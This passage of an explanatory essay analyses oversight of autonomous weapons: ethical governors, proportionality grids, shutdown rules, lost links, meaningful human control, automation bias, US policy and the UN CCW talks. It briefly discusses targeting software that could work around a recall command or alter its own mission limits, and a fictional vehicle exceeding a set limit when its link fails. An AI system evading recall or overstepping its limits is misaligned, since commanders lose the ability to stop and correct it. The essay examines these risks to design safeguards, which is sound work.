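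Someone also has to decide what the system does when no rule applies or evidence is missing. Arkin's design is cautious about obligations, since the robot attacks only if an order calls for it, but permissive about prohibitions. The rule about landmarks applies only when the software asserts that a landmark is near, so it doesn't cover a landmark missing from the map. A governor relying on the outdated intelligence reportedly behind the strike on the school in Minab would probably not have identified a school to protect.

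A designer could reverse this default and require positive evidence that no protected building is near. The weapon would then hold fire wherever its map was incomplete, which would be most places in a war. That may be the right choice for a munition used against lorries, but a crew whose ship is under missile attack would find it hard to accept. Some obligations are also worded broadly. An order that "enemy convoys must be engaged" covers every enemy convoy, so only the prohibitions limit which ones the weapon attacks.

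Operators can overrule a refusal in this design by switching off individual constraints. Arkin's group paired the governor with a "responsibility advisor", which includes an override that stops the robot. Communications of the ACM compares this override to a big red button. It makes sense for stopping the robot to be easier than switching off a constraint. A mistaken stop may make the mission fail or, in the worst case, lead to the deaths of the people the weapon was defending, but a mistaken permission can kill people who were never a threat. A tired operator under pressure is also more likely to want to permit an attack than to stop one.

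### Why proportionality resists encoding

Unlike a prohibition on attacking hospitals, which can be applied as a yes-or-no test, the rule of proportionality requires comparing harm with military advantage. Arkin's prototype turned that comparison into a grid. People rated each target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and the software classed the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 justified low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. These values were hypothetical, and the grid is of interest for its structure.

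The form assigns a number to the target, but military advantage depends on the operation. Suppose two bridges cross a river. While both stand, destroying one only lengthens the enemy's route, so it might rate a 2. Once the first is down, destroying the second traps a division on the wrong bank, so the second rates a 5. A day later the division has surrendered and the attackers want to cross the river themselves, so the bridge is worth more to them standing. The second bridge looks the same throughout. Headquarters could send the weapon a new number each time, but then officers would be judging the advantage themselves and using the grid only to look up the result.

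At level 5, the highest, the grid permits high damage and sets no limit above that. But the law requires civilian harm to be taken into account however valuable the target is.

Proportionality is also a judgement that people make case by case. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes it as an assessment that commanders must make for themselves, not compliance with an objective measure. International case law does test the result against what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided, but two reasonable commanders can disagree about the same strike. A grid has to give one answer. If that answer is poor, every weapon carrying the grid repeats it, while a commander's bad judgement affects one strike and the next officer may do better.

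The strongest reply is that people use rough numbers too. The New York Times reported in 2003 that American air commanders in the invasion of Iraq needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. More recently, Israeli officers reportedly applied allowances for civilian deaths to strikes on people on Lavender's list. If armed forces already work from a number, a machine could apply it more consistently than tired staff.

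This reply succeeds against anyone who compares machines with an ideal commander. Where staff apply an allowance mechanically, encoding it loses little, though that is equally a criticism of the staff. But the Iraq figure, unlike Arkin's grid, determined who had to decide. A strike expected to kill ten civilians was well under the limit, but it still needed a judgement about whether the target was worth it, and it was unlawful if the target was an empty lorry. Software can copy the practice of sending hard cases to a person, and it can refuse every strike above a fixed level of harm, but neither rule establishes whether a strike below that level is proportionate.

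### Holding fire when uncertain

Arkin's design compares the software's certainty about a target with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is below the threshold, the robot may not fire, though it can move or look again to improve its view. Unlike a grid of acceptable harm, this constraint doesn't require an estimate of what the target is worth.

A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence figure is reliable. Devitt imagines a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy lorry. That figure describes how well the object fits what the software learned, and it may be a fair guide in weather like that in the training pictures. But if the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or fog is making every vehicle look like a lorry, the robot still reports 95%. Suppose that 95 of 100 such reports are right in clear weather,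 but only 60 of 100 in fog. A threshold of 90%, or even 94%, would let all 100 through in both cases.

A confidence threshold protects only against uncertainty that the software can detect. People have to cover other sources of error by relying on the confidence score only in certain weather, in certain places or against certain enemy tactics. A cap on the number of engagements works as a backstop only if a person has to reset the count. If the count resets automatically after an hour, the cap only slows the rate of errors.

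### Recall, shutdown and self-deactivation

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS asks states to ensure that people can switch these weapons off "in a timely manner", and/or that the weapons have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation. These mechanisms disable a weapon without an order.

These terms come from the law on landmines. Under the 1996 mines protocol, a self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a self-deactivating backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup must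 deactivate 99% of them.

The draft on autonomous weapons has no such figures, and its "and/or" would allow a munition that shuts down on a radio command but has no timer, so nothing would stop it if the radio failed. Requiring both a radio shutdown and a timer would close this gap for weapons that can carry both. States have accepted a numerical failure rate before, in the mines protocol.

What counts as "timely" also depends on the weapon. A stop command that takes ten seconds to arrive is fast enough for a patrolling boat but too late for a munition five seconds from impact. Shutting a weapon down can also do harm, since a munition that destroys itself over a street drops debris on it.

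The software should treat the stop command as a constraint. A planner that scores targets destroyed by the end of the mission will score lower if somebody recalls the weapon, so if the designer treats recall as just another penalty, the planner can score higher by working around it. Arkin's design avoids this conflict for lethal force by placing the check after the planner, where a high score cannot override it.

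These limits also depend on the weapon being unable to change them. A cap of three engagements, for example, is ineffective if the software can change the number. The December draft addresses this with a rule on changes to mission parameters. Israel and China found a later version of the rule too strict. In its statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch summarises the later version as an assurance that "only a human" can make such changes, and asks states to retain it along with the ability to deactivate the weapon.

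It may be hard to say what "the system" is. The report that the group adopted in September 2026 requires only that the weapons and components operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that the components that find, validate and strike a target in a network may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance which of them make up the weapon. Suppose an analysis program on a distant server sends a drone a new list of target types, with no person involved. If the server is part of the system, the system has modified its own parameters. Otherwise, the drone has only received an instruction, which a narrow reading of the rule would allow. Shutdown raises the same question, because the server could still send its list to another drone after the first is switched off.

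According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but it also drops earlier references to the design and development of these weapons. That omission matters more for shutdown than for most limits, because a commander can shorten a mission on the day but cannot add a self-destruct mechanism that the manufacturer left out.

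### When communications are lost

Operators cannot recall a weapon that has lost contact with them. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand whether it should carry on or stop, and stopping is not always safer.

Suppose a weapon's instructions were sound when the link failed, and in each later minute there is a 2% chance that something makes them wrong, such as refugees arriving. Carrying on after such a change does harm of 40. Stopping when nothing has changed loses the mission's value. By the same arithmetic as for the airliner, carrying on has the better expected result until the chance that a change has happened reaches the mission's value divided by the sum of that value and 40.

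| Value of carrying on | Chance of a change at which stopping becomes better | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| **1** (hunting supply lorries) | 2.4% | About 1 minute |
| **10** (covering a retreat) | 20% | About 11 minutes |
| **100** (shielding a crewed ship from missiles) | 71% | About an hour |

The figures are invented, but they show how the same failure can require different responses, and why the best response may be to continue for a while and then stop. The last row also shows the danger of treating everything as a trade-off, because the weapon would continue even when its instructions were more likely wrong than right. But a constraint that ended every mission once the chance of a change passed 5% would stop the second and third after about two and a half minutes, and the people on the ship might die as a result. It would be better to ensure that the ship's defence never depends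 on a fragile link.

Links also seldom fail at random, so the loss of a link is a sign that an enemy is active nearby. An enemy who knows that a weapon always stops when it loses contact can disarm it with a jammer. If the weapon always continues, an enemy who knows this can use jamming to cut it off from the only people who could tell it that the enemy has left and civilians have arrived.

Designers have several options for a weapon that loses its communications link. It could finish an engagement that a person had already approved but start no new ones, or fly to a place where the link usually works. It could keep watching without firing, or wait out a short interruption, since the cause may only be a hill or building blocking the signal. Which of these is possible depends on fuel and on whether the weapon can land. All these options separate the use of force from the machine's other functions,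 and in most missions force is the part that most needs a person. Missile defence is the exception, because the danger there comes from holding fire.

### Advance control directives

If nobody can contact the weapon once it is deployed, somebody must answer these questions beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes recording the answers in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt notes that advance care directives emerged in the 1970s, largely so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life.

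A directive for a weapon would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it needs, and the types of mission it may carry out. It would also set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, and the records the weapon must keep. It would state which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's. While out of contact, the weapon would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, act only within the directive's limits, and send its log when communications resume.

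The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. Devitt focuses mainly on systems that operate too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The team would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as those that respond to cyberattacks, until they could examine each decision, and would speed up simulations of slow ones, such as an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. The commander would then sign it. More senior commanders would need at least a summary understanding and would accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

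That responsibility extends to what the system fails to do. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should help the people aboard if helping would reveal the vessel's position. Omitting this case from the directive is in effect a decision not to help, because the vessel will sail on.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) had already described part of this idea. Its responsibility advisor makes operators and commanders explicitly accept responsibility before the mission, and the governor's algorithm permits lethal force only while someone has accepted that responsibility. Devitt adds the long preparation, without which accepting responsibility could be a formality.

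Devitt also supplies the most damaging evidence against the proposal. After more than 40 years, extensive research finds that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients and doctors rarely discuss the possibilities in enough depth and the clinical situation changes quickly. War changes at least as quickly, and the opponent wants the plan to fail. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. The reply is that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and will not change their minds. This helps with rapid change only if the situation also stays within what the directive's writers imagined. Unlike a human subordinate who sees that an order no longer makes sense, a machine that strictly follows its directive can't depart from it.

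The medical comparison is also weak because a patient who signs a directive accepts the consequences personally, while civilians near a weapon haven't agreed to its use. Devitt answers a version of this objection by saying that commanders also run risks, including legal liability and the lasting distress of having caused a wrongful death. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't amount to consent by the people who would be hit.

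Recording the commander's attitude to risk is also legally awkward. Devitt expects individual commanders' preferences to change what the machines may do, and regards this as part of the discretion the law gives commanders. Two identical weapons over the same road could then accept different risks to the same civilians because different officers had signed off on their settings. Human commanders already differ in this way, but recording the difference as a setting makes it easier to ask whether both settings are reasonable. A government might prefer to fix a limit that commanders cannot relax.

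Signing a directive also does not give an officer control over the weapon. Devitt accepts that a commander who received partial or misleading information cannot be morally responsible for the result, and elsewhere warns of soldiers who take the blame for systems they had little power over. An officer could end up in that position by signing a 200-page directive about software that nobody can fully explain, with a deployment due in the morning. To prevent this, officers would need the time and authority to refuse. Directives would also need an expiry date, so that an officer who has left the theatre is not still held responsible for a weapon that someone else has launched.

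## Writing human judgement and control into the requirements

An officer who signs a directive for a weapon, or an operator who approves every strike, may still have little control over what the weapon does. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for the control it thought people should keep over individual attacks. Governments and researchers have argued ever since about what such control requires.

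*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for UN delegates, starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control. The second premise is harder to write into a requirement, because the weapon's log will show a human decision before every shot whether or not the operator understood the situation.

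### Sixty approvals an hour

Suppose a program watches a road and proposes strikes on lorries it classifies as military. One operator receives 60 proposals an hour, six of them mistaken, and has to approve or reject each one. To check a proposal properly, the operator has to watch earlier video, consult a map of civilian sites and ask whether anyone else has seen the lorry. This takes four minutes and catches 80% of the mistakes. Suppose also that the operator never rejects a correct proposal. All the figures are invented.

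| | Mistaken strikes per hour | Correct strikes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator approves everything** | 6 | 54 |
| **Operator checks 15 at random and approves the other 45 unseen** | 4.8 | 54 |
| **Four operators check 15 each** | 1.2 | 54 |
| **Operator checks 15 and lets the other 45 lapse** | 0.3 | 13.5 |

In the second row, the operator works without a pause and prevents one mistaken strike in five. Glancing at every proposal for a minute would prevent more only if a glance caught more than a fifth of the mistakes. The first two rows would look almost the same in the log, with 60 approvals in one and about 59 in the other.

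An operator's approval is nominal if it would not stop a mistaken proposal. Whether it would depends on the setting as well as the number of proposals an hour. If 60 missiles fly at a ship across an empty sea, an operator can rightly approve firing at all of them, because the important decision was to switch the gun on there. On the road, approval is partly nominal when one operator receives more than 15 proposals an hour, and mostly nominal at 60.

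### What the main accounts require

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control. First, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Second, the user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. Third, people must act while that information is current, and timely intervention must be possible. The intervention may come from another system instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Fourth, somebody must be accountable.

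Their most demanding rule is that a person must judge each attack at the tactical level. A general's order for a whole campaign does not count, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But the law does not define how large an attack may be, and one attack can include several strikes on several objects. The commander on the road could call the whole hour a single attack and judge it once. Roff and Moyes foresee this, and want the requirement for control to stop armed forces from defining an attack so broadly that nobody knows enough to judge it, but they don't say how broad is too broad.

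In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre derive their standard for human control from weapons already in use. They want operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. They also want designers to build and test the weapon for effective control, and armed forces to train its operators. Their example of what this standard excludes is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light comes on.

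Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed in 2014. It required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that someone who has thrown a stone cannot abort the attack. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only sensor data and perhaps seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control, because the pilot understands the weapon and the situation.

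This is a fair objection to a standard that almost no weapon could meet, but a standard that every accepted weapon passes cannot be used to show that an accepted practice is poor. The stone is also a weak comparison because it lands within seconds of the decision to throw it, while a loitering munition may fly for hours. On the road, the operator fails Horowitz and Scharre's test because there is no time to read the information, even if it is available.

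Other scholars of law and ethics reject a single standard for all weapons and propose that states agree on if-then rules, which would set the level of human control according to the mission, the place and how the system works. For example, a supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that only intercepts missiles in an area with little else in it. The levels come from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. From highest to lowest, a person selects the target, chooses among targets that a program suggests, approves the program's choice, or can only veto it. At the lowest level, nobody intervenes after activation. One of the top two levels would apply unless states had agreed on an exception, so a government that wanted looser control would have to argue for it.

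Under that default, the operator on the road would have to choose among several lorries instead of approving one. This makes it harder to approve by reflex, although an operator in a hurry can still pick the first item on every list. The levels specify who acts but not how carefully, so an operator who approves two strikes a day is at the same level as one who approves 60 an hour.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, bases control much more on two conditions than on who activates the system. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons concern. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Santoni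 de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from a theory of free will that holds people responsible for actions that come from their own way of deciding, provided it responds to reasons.

If a school bus joins the lorries and the program proposes a strike on it, tracking fails in the program, and an operator's approval does not restore it. A weapon with no operator could meet both conditions, but it would be difficult to make it respond to the reasons that matter most in war. For example, whether striking a lorry is worth the risk to a nearby house depends on the operation, and software that has no representation of the operation cannot take it into account.

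### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that continuous supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous system because supervision slows the machine to human speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. They borrow the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but base it on mission command, the military practice in which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and a subordinate decides how to carry it out.

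In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

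Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative. It is probably the right choice for an ambulance, because the soldier needs surgery and the limit only concerned time. But a weapon that reasoned the same way could leave its search area because the link had failed and the mission seemed important. The American directive instead requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to stop or ask its operator. Designers would therefore have to separate the limits that the machine may exceed from those it may not.

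The researchers also use the story as evidence. In an earlier assessment, the answer to whether machines can follow several principles of mission command, such as understanding a commander's intent, was "yes and no". The researchers change these answers to "yes", partly because the vehicle in the story follows the principles. But the vehicle is fictional and succeeds because its creators decided it would, so the story clarifies the proposal but doesn't support it. The researchers do accept that trust runs only one way, and that shared understanding between people and machines is an unsolved research problem.

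In the road example, a commander following this model would no longer require approval for every strike. The program would refer the 15 proposals it rated least certain to the operator and carry out the rest. If four of the six mistakes were among those 15, the operator would catch 3.2 of them on average, leaving 2.8 mistaken strikes instead of 4.8. But if five of the mistaken lorries looked exactly like military ones, only one mistake would reach the operator and 5.2 mistaken strikes would go ahead on average. Like a confidence threshold, the model works only when the program can identify which of its proposals are doubtful.

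The accounts would have designers build different things and inspectors look for different evidence.

| | What a designer builds | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Roff and Moyes** | A weapon that displays its current goals, fails safely and waits for an order before each attack | Whether it behaves as forecast, and whether each order covers one identifiable attack |
| **Horowitz and Scharre** | An interface that shows the target, the weapon's state and the surroundings | Test and training records, and what was on the screen when the operator decided |
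| **Control that varies with weapon and setting** | Modes for choosing, approving and vetoing, with a lock on modes the rules exclude | Whether the mode in use was allowed for that mission and place |
| **Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven** | Software whose output changes when a morally relevant fact changes | Paired tests, such as the same scene with and without a school bus, and an interview with the person responsible |
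| **Hepworth and colleagues** | A way to enter intent, limits and reporting triggers, and to confirm that the machine has registered them | Whether the machine stayed within its limits and reported when it should have |

Equipment and records are the easiest things to inspect. But most accounts of human control depend on whether the operator thought about the target, which is much harder to establish.

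### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distinguishes it from failing to understand the system and from knowing too little about the surroundings. The distinction matters for design because training may help operators understand the system, and better displays may show them more of the surroundings, but a well-informed operator can still defer to the machine.

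Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of photographs, each marked as an enemy or an ally. They then saw one of the photographs again without its mark, and had to remember the mark and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

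The participants were not trained soldiers, and they could rely only on their memory of a photograph they had seen briefly. Someone who is unsure and believes the advice is better than chance has some reason to follow it. An operator who can replay the video is better placed to check the advice. The experiment is still strong evidence that warning people that a machine makes mistakes doesn't protect them from those mistakes.

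In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that familiarises operators with a system could therefore increase their over-reliance on it. The sample represented the general public, so the pattern may differ among soldiers.

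More accurate software can also make mistakes harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. If the program on the road improved until only 1% of its proposals were mistakes, the operator would see one mistake every 100 minutes. The total harm would fall, but the human check would probably become weaker as commanders came to trust the system more.

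One of Yuval Abraham's sources on Lavender described spending about 20 seconds on each name, a third of the time the operator on the road has. The source did this dozens of times a day and reported adding nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Abraham's sources said the check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes Abraham's account.

Designers can make it harder for operators to defer to the machine. The software can hide its recommendation until the operator has recorded a judgement, though this takes longer. It can also treat silence as refusal, so that proposals lapse when the operator is overloaded. An inspector can measure how often operators still defer wrongly by inserting proposals known to be false. If an operator approves 16 out of 20 false proposals, the operator's review catches only 20% of such mistakes, however long it takes. Inserting false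 proposals is safe only in exercises, or when something else prevents the weapon from firing, and operators may learn to spot them.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and provide training and understandable interfaces. It sets no limit on how many approvals one person may handle.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

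Since 2012, the American standard, Directive 3000.09, has required weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard does not use the word "control". Horowitz and Scharre list the measures the 2012 version required for this purpose, including safeties in hardware and software, protection against tampering, time limits, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training. An inspector could confirm all of these without learning how much judgement anyone had exercised over a particular strike.

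The phrase does not specify whose judgement counts, how long before the strike a person may exercise it, or whether it must be about the particular object or only a class of objects. The commander on the road could argue that the appropriate judgement was the decision to send the system there. On that reading, the approvals are not required, so the requirement is met even if they are nominal.

Defenders of the phrase want this flexibility because situations differ. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the United States argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every context, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre give three examples. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to decide whether someone is a combatant. A pilot on a planned strike relies on lawyers and commanders who approved the target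 beforehand. A ship's defensive gun must fire too quickly for anyone to press a button first. A rule requiring a minute's thought before each shot would get people on the ship killed, yet it would be far too lax for the planned strike.

The examples show that the level of human judgement has to vary, but the Department of Defense could still state a level for each class of weapon and mission, much as the if-then rules would. The better argument against written levels is that technology changes faster than rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, makes this argument in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, predicting that any policy will be outdated within six months. That is a reason to revise the levels often, and a broad principle could remain in force between revisions.

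### The American rules in 2026

President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days in a national security memorandum in June 2026, so the deadline fell in early September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency report relaying a Washington Post investigation.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each engagement, which the directive does not require for autonomous weapons. The official's statement is true only if the person who launched the weapon counts as being in the loop, and by that standard almost every weapon has a human in the loop.

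Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that removing people from these decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating the directive in 2022, worries less about the rewrite, because armed forces want weapons that work. But he told NOTUS that Congress could usefully put the central role of human decisions into law.

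The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to allow people to supervise and stop them, and would have to record how they selected targets. The draft would also forbid using the technology to decide on a nuclear launch, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

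NOTUS complains that the text does not specify what human judgement would look like, while the Arms Control Association treats the list of features as an attempt to do so. Both are partly right, because the list describes what the machine must allow, but the operator on the road could have a machine with every listed feature and still approve 60 strikes an hour.

The committee took much of its wording from other bills, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the context in which the weapon operates, being able to supervise and stop the use of force, and ensuring that the force is lawful. But the duties to provide for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design".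 If a manufacturer builds a munition without a radio, nobody can supervise it in flight, and the manufacturer can argue that this design exempts it from the duty to provide for supervision.

Other parts of Kelly's bill are firmer. The duties to give operators enough information and to record their actions lack that qualifier, though all the design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Operators would be regularly tested on identifying targets without the system, and could report concerns without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would also collect reports of cases where a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. These reports would show how many mistakes operators had caught, which could help reveal when human approval was only a formality.

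### The dispute with AI companies

Companies that supply AI models have tried to set limits of their own. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes how the Pentagon pressed Anthropic in early 2026 to change its terms of use, which prohibit using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", though the armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

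A few hours after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to the reported wording, the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The directive requires human judgment, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the limit may change without an amendment to the contract.

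The Pentagon's general position, an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. A democratic argument also supports this view, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic's objection is strongest on reliability, because a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails. Varella cites five academics who conclude that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable demands from governments. A company's terms bind only its own products, and a rival can quickly offer looser terms.

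### The control wording in the UN text

The December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in use and across a weapon's life cycle. "Context-appropriate" gives states much the same flexibility as the American "appropriate", but the draft adds "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part with specific obligations for these weapons. This made it easier for states to accept existing law while resisting the phrase.

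At the session in March 2026, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith is an attitude, which an inspector can hardly check. The operator on the road may honestly believe that all 60 strikes are lawful. Many delegations rejected the proposal as too weak. Some states objected that terms such as "human control" do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the better question was whether the safeguards would meet the challenges of this century.

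By September the draft also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch asked states to keep this language and to add the word "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Otherwise a government could argue that a weapon's own software supplied the control.

Most of this was removed on the last day of the session. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and the reference to ethical considerations. It also narrows international law to humanitarian law, leaving out human rights law, which matters most when police use such weapons. According to Tan, the deletions also included a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike.

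The deletions remove nearly all of Roff and Moyes's first element of control, which was predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The adopted report still requires human judgement and control. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the report also requires that people can understand the expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A commander can understand those effects only if the weapon is fairly predictable, so a government could argue that the report still implies part of the deleted requirement.

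Tan describes a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers outside. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, while smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Tan adds that the 2023 American directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. This suggests that the United States objects less to the safeguards than to an international text that would hold it to them.

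All 128 states accepted the result, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report restricts legitimate research or obliges states to share source code or training data. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", but wanted it to be the basis for a treaty.

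### "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"

When the Review Conference met in November, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

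Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements, and by about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia's chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

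The mandate to "elaborate" an instrument commits states to drafting a text and deciding later whether it will be binding. A mandate to "negotiate" one would have committed them to bargaining over its terms, although even that version no longer promised a treaty. When its two-year mandate ends, the expert group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

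According to a United Nations transcript, Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it still considered existing law adequate and that these weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on its form and methods. The United States also argues that existing law is enough.

The majority replies that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The chair told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Austria argues that without common rules there will be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

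The majority's claim about a gap is weaker than Austria's point, since the law already binds whoever launches a weapon. Austria's point is strong because, if each state decides for itself what control requires, a government can count 60 hurried approvals an hour as human control, and no other state can point to a rule that government has broken. Russia and the United States could answer that compliance with a common rule would be very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect the software or sit beside the operator. Records of how long operators took to decide and how often they refused would help, but armed forces seldom show them to other countries.

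The consensus rule also applies to the new mandate, so any definition of control will have to satisfy the states that want the loosest one. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to write them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the convention's members had agreed only to restrict the mines. They got a much stronger treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

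## Testing whether a system meets its specification

Whatever rules a government adopts on human control, somebody has to find out whether a particular weapon follows them and does its job. Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification matches what the users need.

Suppose an army buys an automatic gun to defend a supply depot against small drones. The specification requires it to engage at least 95% of the drones that enter its area, to fire at no more than one bird in 1,000, and to stop within two seconds of an operator's command. Testers fly 400 drones at the gun and it engages 392. It fires at none of the 5,000 birds that pass, and it always stops in time, so it passes verification.

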